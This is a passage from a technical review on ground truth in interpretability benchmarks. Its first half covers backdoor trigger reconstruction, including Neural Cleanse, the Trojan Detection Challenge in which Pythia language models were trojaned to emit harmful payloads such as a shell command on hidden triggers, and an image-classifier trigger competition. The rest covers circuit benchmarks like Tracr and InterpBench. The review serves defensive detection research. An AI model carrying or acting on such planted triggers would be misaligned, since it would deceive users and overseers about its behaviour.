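Trigger reconstruction starts from the network alone and searches for an input pattern that sets off the backdoor behaviour. Bolun Wang and colleagues introduced the best-known method, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the procedure. For each label, the method searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign that label to images of other classes. If one pattern is much smaller than the rest, the method treats it as a backdoor trigger.

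Suppose the patterns for ten labels have sizes 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. Neural Cleanse multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which gives 14.8. The smallest pattern is 80 below the median, or 5.4 times 14.8, while the largest is 20 above it, or only 1.3 times 14.8. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the reasoning is that a backdoor brings the target class closer to all the others along one direction, so a smaller change is enough to reach it.

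The search favors small patterns, so it need not return the trigger that the designer used. If 50 of the yellow square's 400 pixels are enough to activate the backdoor, the best solution is those 50 pixels. The search can also return a completely different pattern. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, notes that recovered triggers do not always match the original and can differ between runs. It adds that the original trigger can still succeed at a considerable rate after a network is retrained to ignore a mismatched one. In those cases, the two patterns must work through at least partly different mechanisms.

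*Pick your Poison* (2023) reports that Neural Cleanse can find a highly successful trigger for any class, including classes without a backdoor. For the airplane class in CIFAR-10, the recovered pattern looked like an airplane, so it makes sense that adding it to a photograph would lead a network to classify the photograph as an airplane. Ordinary features of the target class can also produce the target label in a backdoored network, so a pattern that works but differs from the planted trigger is not necessarily a side effect of the backdoor.

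### The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023

For a competition at the NeurIPS conference, the organisers fine-tuned two Pythia language models, with 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters, to produce 100 harmful strings, called payloads, in response to triggers. Each payload had ten triggers, which gave 1,000 pairs in each model. One trigger was an innocent sentence about investing in the company Magic Leap, and its payload was a shell command. Entrants received all the payloads, the triggers for 20 of them, and the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. They had to find the triggers for the other 80. Suri explains in *My submission to the TDC Trojan Detection Challenge* that the task asked for the exact triggers used in training, so finding other inputs that produced the payloads was not enough.

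Maloyan, Verma and colleagues (2024), in *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, set out the two scores. One measures how closely the model's output matches the payload when it receives a submitted trigger. The other, recall, measures how closely the submissions match the planted triggers. For each payload it is

(1/|Y|) × sum over planted triggers y of (max over submissions x of BLEU(x, y))

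where Y is the set of planted triggers and BLEU is a measure of overlap in words and short phrases. The winning entry for the smaller model scored 0.987 for producing the payloads but only 0.167 for recall. Randomly chosen sentences of a similar kind would have a recall of 0.14 to 0.17 because some of their words match by accident.

The winning team, Straznickas, Thompson and Sklar (2024), reports the same result in *Takeaways from the NeurIPS 2023 Trojan Detection Competition*. They could make the models produce every payload on their own computers, and scored 97% and 98% on the official leaderboards, but no entrant achieved more than 17% recall. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a best recall of about 0.17 from experiments on the challenge models. It suggests that the gap will widen in larger models, whose extra weights offer more ways to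 encode triggers that can't be told apart from normal behaviour, but nobody has tested this yet.

Straznickas and colleagues also started a search at each planted trigger to check whether small changes to the text made the payload more likely. The search found no improvement for about 33% of the planted triggers in the final version of the smaller model and for 5.5% in an earlier version. Most planted triggers therefore had a neighbour that worked better, so a search for the most effective input would normally move away from the supposed right answer. Both teams tried objectives that might favour the planted triggers, without success.

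Some of the successful inputs may have had nothing to do with the planting. With enough searching, people can find text that makes an ordinary language model produce many chosen strings. The entrants had the original model, so they could have tested for this by running the same inputs on it. However, when Straznickas and colleagues started the search for one payload at a known trigger for an unrelated payload, it finished much sooner than from random text, sometimes after one to three steps. This suggests a connection to the planting, and they speculate that the training linked the triggers inside the model. If so, the list of 1,000 separate pairs that the organisers trained into the model may be a poor description of what it learned.

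Recall near chance could also mean that the task was too hard. Straznickas and colleagues note that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, recovering the planted trigger may be impossible for some backdoors. But the challenge gave entrants the list of payloads, a set of example triggers and the original model, which a real investigator would rarely have.

### Casper and colleagues' benchmark and competition

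Casper and colleagues used backdoors to test feature-synthesis tools, which generate pictures of what a network responds to. They planted 12 triggers of three types in one ImageNet network, along with four that they kept secret. The success rates, measured on images that the network had not been trained on, varied widely by type:

| Type of trigger | Number | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Small picture pasted into the image | 4 | 92–98% |
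| Image redrawn in a certain style, such as jaguar fur | 4 | 82–100% |
| Ordinary object already in the photograph, such as a fork | 4 | 31–43% |
| Secret ordinary object | 4 | 18–40% |

The planting had some effect even for ordinary objects, despite their low rates. The network labeled 31% of photographs with a fork as "cicada", which is far above chance with 1,000 possible labels. But it gave the other 69% different labels, and "fork" may be too broad a description of what it learned. It might respond mainly to metal tines on a plate, for instance. An automatic detector chose which training photographs contained a fork, so the network would have been trained on the detector's mistakes too.

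To score the tools, Casper and colleagues showed the pictures generated by each tool to 100 people and asked them to choose the trigger from eight options. With the best tool, people chose correctly only 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing, and no tool worked for the style triggers. People could choose correctly from a partial picture, since three tines are enough to pick "fork", but they could not report a trigger that was not on the list.

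The competition that followed, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024), produced a new record on the 12 known triggers. Entrants also tried to name four secret triggers. Two of the five entries named all four, and 15 of the 20 guesses were right. Four entries identified the chair, although it had the lowest success rate of any trigger, at 17.6%. So a trigger that works on fewer than one image in five can still leave a clear trace in the network.

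One entry guessed "boxing gloves" for the label "punching bag", whose secret trigger was a potted plant, and "barrel" for the label "drum", whose trigger was a carrot. Boxing gloves often appear near punching bags and a barrel looks like a drum, so both may well push the network towards those labels. One team, whose method generates typical images for a label, warned that strong natural features tend to hide weaker ones such as backdoors. If that happened here, the benchmark marked a correct description of the network as wrong.

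### Is an unintended trigger a wrong answer?

Casper and colleagues say that known triggers make it possible to tell whether an interpretation is causally correct. If a tool produces a fork, the designer can confirm the answer, because forks were planted as a trigger and are known to affect the network. But the list of planted triggers can't show that a tool is wrong when it produces something else, such as boxing gloves. Someone has to test the network on images of boxing gloves to find out whether they affect it too.

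The right verdict also depends on what the user wants. An investigator who needs to know what an attacker did, perhaps to search old records for uses of the trigger, is not helped by a different input that has the same effect. For a company deciding whether to release a model, any short text that produces a dangerous command is a problem, whatever its origin. By that standard, the winners of the 2023 challenge succeeded almost completely. Finding unintended triggers is also useful to someone repairing a model, but removing them can leave the planted one working. The same difficulty arises for language models fine-tuned with hidden quirks, where a tool may find a behaviour that the designers never meant to train.

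Comparing the backdoored network with the original can show whether planting the backdoor created an unintended trigger. Boxing gloves that lead both networks to answer "punching bag" reveal an ordinary association, but if they do so only in the backdoored network, the planting has had a side effect that belongs in the reference explanation. The two entries that named all four secret triggers both used this comparison. One of them, TextCAVs, ranked concepts by how much more sensitive the backdoored network was to them than an ordinary network. Looking for what the planting changed suits a benchmark with a planted answer better than looking for what the network responds to.

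A pattern has to work on the backdoored network, but that doesn't prove it works for the reason a person would give. Casper and colleagues point out that a generated picture may influence a network through a hidden pattern instead of the object that people see in it. A picture that looks like a fork might get a full score even if the network is responding to something else in it. Running the network on photographs of real forks would test whether it responds to forks.

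Current practice screens mainly for failed backdoors. The US Department of Commerce's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* collection includes models that the government's TrojAI programme trained but never released, some because their accuracy or their trigger's success rate was too low. All three "tench" networks would pass that screen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) has a section on "natural trojans" in large language models, so the programme did consider triggers that nobody planted. Trigger identification has also spread to time-series forecasting. *Trojan horse hunt in deep forecasting models* (2026) describes a European Space Agency competition in which entrants had to identify triggers hidden in forecasting models.

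A benchmark can avoid much of the problem by reporting separate scores for whether an answer works and whether it matches the planted trigger. The 2023 challenge measured both but ranked entrants by the average. The winner scored a near-perfect 0.987 on the first measure and 0.167, no better than chance, on the second, but the average of 0.577 looks like a mediocre result on a single task. Testing the mismatches can also take little work. The image competition produced only five wrong guesses, and checking them would have meant running two networks on photographs of a few everyday objects.

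## Do compiled and circuit-trained transformers run the circuit on their label?

Someone who plants a backdoor chooses which input leads to which output, but the network learns the steps in between during training. Designers of compiled and semi-synthetic transformers plant those steps too. Each of these transformers comes with a circuit as its reference explanation, but the reasons to trust that circuit are very different for compiled and semi-synthetic models.

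### How Tracr turns a program into weights

Lindner and colleagues compile programs written in RASP, a small language whose instructions correspond to the operations of a transformer. An elementwise instruction changes the value at each position independently, for example by tripling it. To move information between positions, a program uses "select", which marks the positions that each position should read from, and then "aggregate", which averages the values at those positions.

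Their sorting program needs only a few such instructions. For each number in the input, it counts how many of the others are smaller. If positions start at zero, that count is the number's place in the sorted list.

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| How many numbers are smaller | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Number whose count matches this position | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Each position selects the number whose count matches it. Aggregating a single value just copies it, so the output is 10, 20, 30.

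Tracr converts the program to a graph and lists the values each variable might take, which is possible because the vocabulary and input length are limited. It then translates each instruction separately. An elementwise instruction becomes a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position on its own. For variables with a fixed set of values, the MLP is a lookup table. A "select" and "aggregate" pair becomes an attention head. Tracr then assigns these parts to layers, gives each variable its own directions, and writes out the weight matrices. In the sorting model, the first attention layer and MLP do the counting, the second attention layer moves the numbers, and the second MLP does nothing.

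None of this depends on what a network learned, so the designer can be as sure of the mechanism as of the compiler. The remaining uncertainty is small. Tracr approximates numerical functions with straight segments, so some values may be slightly off. The designer also has to make a few decisions when turning a program into a list of edges, such as whether to count an input that always equals 1, and the right list can depend on the kind of ablation that defines the circuit.

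A compiled model's weights are mostly zero and unlike those of ordinary networks, so a circuit discovery method tuned on compiled models may be poorly tuned for trained ones.

### What interchange intervention training misses

For each compiled transformer, Gupta and colleagues trained a new network to run the same circuit. They assigned every attention head and MLP in the compiled model to a head or MLP in the same layer of the new one. The new networks have up to four heads per layer, while compiled models usually have one or two, so some of the new networks' heads are outside the circuit.

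The method builds on interchange intervention training (IIT), whose loss penalises any disagreement between a network and a causal model after matching interventions on both. Here the causal model is the compiled model.

To show what this loss misses, Gupta and colleagues describe a network of three components that should compute 3x + 2, with only one component in the circuit. Suppose that component computes 3x + 1, the other two compute x and 1 − x, and the network adds the results. For x = 2, the sum is 7 + 2 − 1 = 8, the correct output. If the circuit component takes its value from x = 5 instead, the sum is 16 + 2 − 1 = 17, the correct output for x = 5. The network passes every such test because the two components outside the circuit always add up to 1.

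Yet swapping only the outside component that computes x changes the output from 8 to 7 + 5 − 1 = 11. It would therefore be correct for a method to report this component, but a benchmark that used the label as ground truth would count a false positive. The circuit component also produces only part of the output, since it computes 3x + 1 and the missing 1 comes from elsewhere.

Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a strictness loss for components outside the circuit:

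Loss( y_b, IntInv(N, b, s, U) )

U is an outside component of the network N, IntInv is the output when U takes its value from the source input s, and y_b is the correct output for the base input b. In the example, the swap gives 11 instead of the correct 8, so the squared-error loss is 9. Training lowers the loss by making the component's effect on the output independent of the input. A third term, the behaviour loss, compares the network's ordinary output with the correct one.

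The strictness loss still allows a component outside the circuit to contribute a constant. For example, the circuit component could compute 3x while an outside component always outputs 2. No swap would reveal this, because the constant is the same for every input.

### How well do InterpBench's models match their labels?

Of InterpBench's 86 models, 85 are based on compiled programs. GPT-4 wrote 26 of these programs, and the other 59 came from TracrBench, a 2024 collection by Hannes Thurnherr and Jérémy Scheurer. The last model is based on a simplified version of a circuit that researchers found by hand in GPT-2 small. That circuit identifies who receives something in a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom met, Tom gave a book to".

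The main evaluation covers 16 of the program-based models. Gupta and colleagues trained each until it scored 100% on validation data by two measures. Interchange intervention accuracy covers swaps inside the circuit, and its strict version is the share of swaps outside the circuit that leave the output unchanged.

Plain IIT left components outside the labelled circuit with large effects, so a benchmark built with it would have had incomplete labels even on networks that passed the benchmark's own test. The strictness loss mostly fixed this. On test data, swapping a single outside component changed at most 9% of outputs in one model, 4% in another and 1% in the other 14. The hand-found circuit in the real GPT-2 small looks much worse by the same measure. Swapping one of its components changed 2.8% of outputs on average, while swapping the first MLP, which the label leaves out, changed 99.9%.

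The trained models also look far more like ordinary transformers than the compiled ones do:

| How the weights came about | Distance from the weights of an ordinary transformer | Similarity to ordinary transformers in a circuit discovery test |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| Trained with IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Trained with SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the weight distributions of models for the same task. The similarity is a correlation, averaged over five tasks, between the models' accuracies after everything a discovery method rejected is ablated. Gupta and colleagues consider the gap between IIT and SIIT too small to interpret.

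They then checked the 16 models with ablations not used in training. The next table shows seven of the models. The number of edges in each label comes from *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which used the same models.

| Task | Edges on the label | Most outputs changed by swapping one outside component | Most outputs changed by zeroing one | Accuracy after mean ablation of all of them |
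|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraction of tokens so far that are "x" | 4 | 9% | 43% | 0% |
| Share of opening minus closing tokens | 8 | 0% | 100% | 53% |
| Label tokens as rare, common or frequent | 6 | 1% | 11% | 95% |
| Extract unique tokens | 8 | 4% | 11% | 89% |
| Copy the input | 2 | 1% | 0% | 63% |
| Odd or even word length | 2 | 0% | 0% | 91% |
| Sentiment from emojis | 2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Zeroing components outside the circuit affected the output in eight of the 16 models. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the circuits may not be entirely correct, or that zero ablation may be unreliable, as many researchers believe.

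Both could be partly right. Suppose a model computes 3x + 2, and a component outside the circuit always contributes the 2. When x is 2, zeroing that component changes the output from 8 to 6. The label correctly shows which components respond to the input, but someone who rebuilt the computation from the circuit alone would get wrong answers. This seems to be the usual case, because most components outside the circuit that had large effects also had small activations that hardly varied. A few did not, including an MLP in a model that counts words by length. Gupta and colleagues say that MLP's role is not well understood.

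One result supports the view that zero ablation is unreliable. In a model that detects spam, zeroing the labelled components changed no outputs, although swapping them had changed every one. Taken at face value, the zeroing result would mean that the model detects spam without its circuit, which is hard to believe unless another component takes over when the circuit is zeroed.

The results of setting all the outside components to their averages at once are harder to dismiss. The model that copies its input fell to 63% accuracy, although changing any one of these components alone had altered at most 1% of its outputs. The model that computes the fraction of "x" tokens gave no correct answers, where correct means within 0.05 of the right value. Only 28.9% of its answers were within 0.1. While 98.9% were within 0.5, the right values all lie between 0 and 1, so a model that always answered 0.5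 would score 100% on that test.

Gupta and colleagues plausibly attribute these drops to the harshness of the test, since averaging many components at once can produce a combination of values that no real input would. A fairer test would set all the components outside the circuit to their values on a single other input, so that those values occur together on a real input.

The results by task are less reassuring than the average, because the evidence for the labels is strongest for the smallest circuits. Of the eight models with no zero-ablation effects, seven have only two edges on their label. All four models with four or more edges showed effects.

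The designers trained the 69 models added after the main evaluation with a stricter method from *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits* (Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso, 2024). The original strictness loss swaps one outside component at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso worried that two outside heads could both do the circuit's job, with a later MLP comparing their outputs and discarding whichever one differed. Swapping either head alone would then leave the model's output unchanged, even though the pair could still influence it. Their version swaps each outside component with 50% probability, so training often changes several together. Most of the later models score just under 100% on the two intervention measures. One that counts how often each token occurs, for example, reached 99.92% inside the circuit and 99.62% outside it.

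### Failed plantings, a defective model and duplicate circuits

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, wanted more models of this kind because they needed many labelled examples to train a graph neural network to recognise circuits. They put 30 more programs from TracrBench through the InterpBench procedure. One did not compile within their time limit. Of the 29 networks they trained, 21 failed to reproduce their program's outputs on new inputs, which left eight.

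Tan and colleagues caught these 21 failed plantings, so none of them is an error in a published benchmark. But the training can fail often, and a designer who skipped the check would have attached a circuit to 21 networks that could not do the task. The failure rate of 21 out of 29 is probably not typical, because InterpBench had already used 59 TracrBench programs and the remaining ones may have been harder.

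The check compares only outputs, so it can't show that the eight networks that passed run the circuits on their labels. Geiger and colleagues' "and" network gave the right answer on all four inputs but lacked the planted mechanism. The SIIT losses make such a mismatch less likely in these eight networks, but only if the losses were close to zero by the end of training.

Tan and colleagues also examined 84 of InterpBench's own models. They excluded one because the released model was defective, though they don't describe the defect. They set aside another 48 because these models had the same circuits as eight they kept, at the level of detail at which InterpBench scores circuits.

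Duplicate circuits are not mistakes in the ground truth. Many of the tasks apply a function such as sine, cosine or the cube root to each number separately, and a compiled model can do any of these with one lookup table. Models with different tables in the same place have the same circuit. But 56 of the 84 models share those eight circuits, so a method that happens to suit them will look better than it should in an average over all the models, and the results are less independent than the number of models suggests.

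Anders and Garriga-Alonso had found a different weakness when they reviewed the models that were public in 2024. Some of the tasks did not work as intended, and others were "pure memorization". When a program doesn't match its description, the circuit label can still be correct, because it comes from the program. The mismatch mainly affects people who use the description to judge an explanation in words. The five tasks that Anders and Garriga-Alonso considered most robust are all among the eight whose models failed the zero-ablation test, so a user can't easily avoid both problems by choosing different models.

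### Do very small gradients penalise some methods?

Gupta and colleagues compared five discovery methods on the 16 main models. ACDC tests edges one by one and removes an edge if doing so hardly changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate the effect of every edge at once. Subnetwork probing, which they tested in two versions, uses gradient descent to learn which parts to keep. ACDC did better than EAP and both versions of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because the gradients in their models are very small.

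The fifth method, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), complicates this explanation because it also relies on gradients, yet its scores were statistically indistinguishable from ACDC's. EAP-IG averages gradients at several points between two inputs, and a small calculation shows why this helps. Suppose a network's probability for the right answer is 1/(1 + e^(−g)), where g is the lead of that answer over the alternative, and that cutting an edge moves g from 10 to −10. The probability falls from almost 1 to almost 0. However, the gradient at g = 10 is only about 0.000045, so an estimate based on that point alone gives a change of 20 × 0.000045 = 0.0009. Averaging the gradient at ten evenly spaced points along the way gives an estimate of 0.998, which is nearly exact.

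So the training probably penalises methods that use the gradient at a single point, but not gradient-based methods in general. Part of the penalty may be fair, because ordinary networks also make very confident predictions. The penalty also seems to depend on the choice of models. Tan and colleagues reran the five methods on 16 models, 15 of them from InterpBench, and measured how well each method ranked labelled edges above the rest, where 1 is perfect. The median was 0.979 for ACDC, 0.975 for EAP-IG, 0.960 for plain EAP and about 0.85 for both versions of subnetwork probing. Plain EAP had done clearly worse than ACDC in the original comparison, but came close to it here.

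### What does it mean when methods miss labelled edges?

Yin and colleagues introduced CircuitLasso, a discovery method that needs less compute. It uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components, with a penalty that sets most of the coefficients to zero, and treats the nonzero ones as edges. They compared it with EAP-IG and EAP on the 16 main models. Missing edges, as opposed to extra ones, made up 81% of the errors for CircuitLasso, 75% for EAP-IG and 72% for EAP. EAP-IG missed the fewest edges, but it still found only about half of a label's edges on average.

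The methods may be missing edges that the networks use, or the labels may include edges that the networks don't use. Yin and colleagues did not test the missed edges, but the results for the simplest models offer some evidence. Nine of the 16 labels have only two edges, and in each of those nine models EAP-IG found one edge, missed the other and added no false ones. In eight of the nine, swapping any labelled component changed the output every time. If the two edges run from the input to a component and from that component to the output, the network must be using both, because information has to enter the component as well as leave it. So for these eight models the label is almost certainly right, and EAP-IG missed an edge that the network uses.

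The ninth model copies its input. Swapping a labelled component in this model changed anywhere from 100% of outputs to none, depending on the component, so at least one labelled component made no difference. The compiled program may contain a step that copying doesn't require, which was then included in the label. If the edge that EAP-IG missed belongs to that component, the benchmark penalised a correct answer. Swapping only the value that passes along this edge would show whether the edge matters.

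Results from Tan and colleagues suggest that many of the misses come from the choice of cut-off. When they allowed EAP-IG no more edges than the label has, it found a median of 58% of the labelled ones. When it could keep a tenth of all the edges in the network, the median rose to 100%. (The median label covers 5.7% of the edges.) So the labelled edges rank high, but some unlabelled edges rank above them. Those unlabelled edges could be noise from the method or connections that the network really uses. The edge labels can't be used to tell which, because SIIT swaps whole components and takes the edges from the compiled program.

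The graph neural network that Tan and colleagues trained can't reveal such errors, because it learns from the labels and is then scored against labels made in the same way. It would reproduce any systematic mistake and still score well. It ranked edges about as well as the established methods, with a median score of 0.946 on the paper's main measure. But its circuits preserved the models' behaviour less well, scoring 0.82 on a measure of faithfulness where ACDC scored 0.96 and edgewise subnetwork probing 0.95. That gap is a reason to report both kinds of score, though it doesn't prove the labels are wrong, since a circuit can also fail by leaving out one essential edge.

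### Training several circuits into one model

Each InterpBench model does only one thing, whereas a language model uses the same components for many purposes. Anders and Garriga-Alonso tried to create a realistic test for sparse autoencoders by training several circuits into one transformer, which they hoped would produce polysemantic neurons (neurons that respond to several unrelated things).

The four hand-written tasks are checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every token that has appeared before. A number at the start of each input specifies the task. The tasks' circuits use separate attention heads but share MLPs, and SIIT trains them all together.

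Random strings of brackets almost never balance, so a network that always answers "unbalanced" is right about 99% of the time. Interchange interventions would also reveal little on such data, because two random strings would both be unbalanced about 98% of the time, and swapping values between them should not change the output. Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore mixed in balanced strings and strings that fail only one of the two conditions for balance.

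Combining tasks created another difficulty, because a swap that changes the task number may give the bracket circuit the letter "c", which has no meaning in that task. Such tokens were replaced with random ones from the right vocabulary before the target output was computed. The network still receives the original letter and no information about which bracket replaced it in the causal model, so it should not be expected to match the planted circuit on these inputs.

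Even a perfect score on the intervention tests would not confirm that the models have polysemantic neurons, which is the main aim. The training makes a whole MLP serve several tasks but doesn't specify how the tasks share its neurons. One task could use half of the neurons and another the other half, and then no neuron would be polysemantic. Anders and Garriga-Alonso did not get as far as testing this, and they describe their models as "hopefully polysemantic".

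They also saw the problem this would cause for anyone using the models. If a sparse autoencoder fails to find a feature for each planted task, the autoencoder may be bad, or SIIT may not have planted what it was supposed to. They call this a chicken-and-egg problem and do not solve it. A researcher could make progress without an autoencoder by swapping the activations of individual neurons and recording which tasks each swap disturbs.

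## Can a model have more than one correct circuit?

InterpBench assigns one circuit to each model and marks any other answer at least partly wrong. This is fair only if no other circuit describes the model equally well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal counterexample. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1. The network therefore returns X, and the path through either A or B is enough on its own to produce that output.

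Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the output stays the same. Suppose they set the outside nodes to 0. The circuit {A} passes, because "A or 0" equals A, which equals X. {B} passes for the same reason, and {A, B} passes because nothing is left to ablate, so only the empty circuit fails. Choosing the smallest circuit that passes eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B} tied. No general preference among circuits can break this tie, because swapping the names of the two nodes gives the same network.

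If a benchmark's reference is {A} and a method returns {B}, the method scores zero on both precision and recall, even though its circuit reproduces every output. If the reference is {A, B}, a method that returns only one path has a recall of one half.

Further interventions can settle the matter. The table compares the network's output with what each circuit predicts.

| Input and intervention | Network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
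|---|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X = 0, A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| X = 0, B set to 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. Setting A to 1 while X is 0 gives A the value it would take on the other input, so these are interchange interventions.

Most circuit discovery methods use noising, which hides such pairs. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes noising from denoising. Noising starts with a normal run, here X = 1, and replaces activations with their values on a corrupted input, here X = 0. Replacing A alone changes nothing, because B still supplies the 1. Denoising starts with the corrupted run and restores the normal activations. Restoring either A or B alone changes the output from 0 to 1, so denoising reveals both paths. If the output required both nodes to be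 1, noising would reveal both and denoising could miss them.

A noising method that removes edges one at a time, as ACDC does, discards whichever of paths A and B it tests first and then has to keep the other, so the order of testing determines which path it reports. A method that estimates each edge's effect separately in the intact network, as edge attribution patching does, can miss both. Chen, Yang and colleagues propose searching with both noising and denoising and comparing the results. Edges that only denoising finds belong to redundant pairs like A and B.

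### When the ablation changes the reference

Even for a compiled transformer, the correct list of edges can depend on the kind of ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC and tested it partly on the Tracr model that computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) calls this model X-Proportion and showed that its reference list of edges did not suit the test.

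In X-Proportion, the attention head that calculates the fraction has a direct edge from the input. The head uses this edge only for each token's position, which indicates which tokens came earlier.

Under zero ablation, the edge counts as part of the circuit because removing it destroys the positional information. Resample ablation preserves that information, since positions are the same in every input. The output therefore does not change, and the edge does not count as part of the circuit under resample ablation.

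Conmy and colleagues included the edge in their reference but used resample ablation in their main experiments. With resample ablation, ACDC had an AUC of 0.679 on X-Proportion and 0.200 on a second compiled model, which reverses lists. (They drew the underlying curves pessimistically, so a score can fall below 0.5.) With zero ablation, ACDC scored 1.000 on both models.

Miller and colleagues kept resample ablation and changed the references instead, removing the edges that resample ablation does not require. ACDC then recovered both circuits perfectly, as did subnetwork probing and head importance scoring, a gradient-based method. The new references can't fully explain the results of those other two methods, because Miller and colleagues had also adapted them to work on edges, as ACDC already did, instead of whole components.

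Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the position codes of the corrupted inputs because resample ablation would otherwise miss parts of the circuit that depend only on position. ACDC's low scores suggest that this did not fully solve the problem.

Both lists of edges describe the compiled program correctly. One includes the computation that tracks position, while in the other, position is treated as given. The mistake was searching for one list and scoring the result against the other.

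The choice of ablation also affects how circuits score in trained models. The hand-found circuit in GPT-2 small that identifies who receives something in a sentence recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name in the original test. When Miller and colleagues ablated individual edges at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median recovery was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the whole model did. They advise researchers to choose the ablation according to their question, using zero ablation if the circuit should include the decision to output a name at all, and mean ablation if they only want to know how the model picks between names.

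Conmy and colleagues had used this circuit and two others found by hand as references, and they admitted that such a "ground-truth" is "not 100% reliable". The people who found the circuits probably included unnecessary edges and missed more important ones.

Their own results for one task show how large the errors could be. In this task, a small language model supplies the next argument name in a Python function's documentation. The reference circuit has 37 edges, which the original researchers suggested but lacked the software to test. The table compares this circuit with the full model and with a circuit that ACDC found.

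| | Edges | Average preference for the right name | Divergence from the full model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Reference circuit | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC circuit | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The reference circuit favours a wrong name when it is run in isolation. ACDC's circuit has an advantage on the preference shown in the table, because ACDC optimised for it, but the circuit also came closer to the model's full output than the reference did. A benchmark that scored ACDC's circuit against the reference would still count at least 61 of its 98 edges as false positives.

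### Counting the circuits in tiny networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tried to count every valid explanation of some very small networks. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly.

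They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.1 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.9 when both are. If activations above 0.3 count as "true", the neuron computes "or". If the cut-off is 0.7, it computes "and". This choice limits how later neurons can be interpreted, but many combinations are still consistent. The 85 circuits averaged about 536 consistent interpretations each, or more than 45,000 in total.

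Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm and searching for it in the network. XOR can be computed as "either input but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers counted 56 such formulas that a network of this depth could implement and tested two of them. Both matched the network perfectly under interchange interventions, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto it.

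The median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, although the decline levelled off after four gates. This gives some reason to expect less ambiguity in networks that use their capacity more fully.

These counts exaggerate the disagreement because adding a useless connection to a valid circuit creates another valid circuit. The "A or B" network would contribute three. The search also relied on deleting everything outside each circuit, and that test couldn't separate {A} from {B}.

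The two matching algorithms are harder to dismiss because they passed interchange interventions. InterpBench relies on much the same test. A perfect score shows that the planted algorithm fits the model, but another algorithm might fit too. InterpBench's strictness loss reduces this risk because the other algorithm would mostly have to use the same components as the planted one, though it could use them in different roles.

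To test a more realistic case, Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. They searched only its last layers, which have three groups of three neurons and one output, and found 3,209 valid circuits. If the earlier layers contain a valid circuit, it can continue through any of the 3,209, so the whole network has at least that many. The ambiguity therefore remains with real data, but the part they searched is about as small as the XOR network, so the result is little evidence of how the number of circuits changes in large models.

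### Do different circuits mean different mechanisms?

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, looked for more than one circuit in GPT-2 small for the task of naming who receives something. They trained a search procedure to choose which edges to keep, then ran it again with a penalty for reusing the same edges. The two resulting circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. With all other edges set to zero, each circuit always scored the right name above the wrong one. The circuits shared only 96 edges, 4.1% of the edges that appear in either.

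Chen, Jin and colleagues attribute this to the way a transformer's components add their outputs to a running total. The right name only needs a higher score than the wrong one, and there are so many possible sets of edges that many of them produce nearly the same total. They prove that such alternative sets exist if the model behaves approximately linearly near the inputs in question. They also criticise benchmarks such as Tracr and InterpBench for assuming there is a single correct explanation.

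Their experiment shows that GPT-2 contains many small networks that can do the task, but the intact model may not rely on all of them. A procedure that optimises which of 32,500 edges to keep may assemble a working circuit from parts that do something else in normal use. Conmy and colleagues found some evidence of this risk when they ran discovery methods on networks with scrambled weights. Subnetwork probing, which also learns which parts to keep, still made some progress on those networks when it used zero ablation. They took this as a sign that the method is somewhat prone to finding circuits that don't exist.

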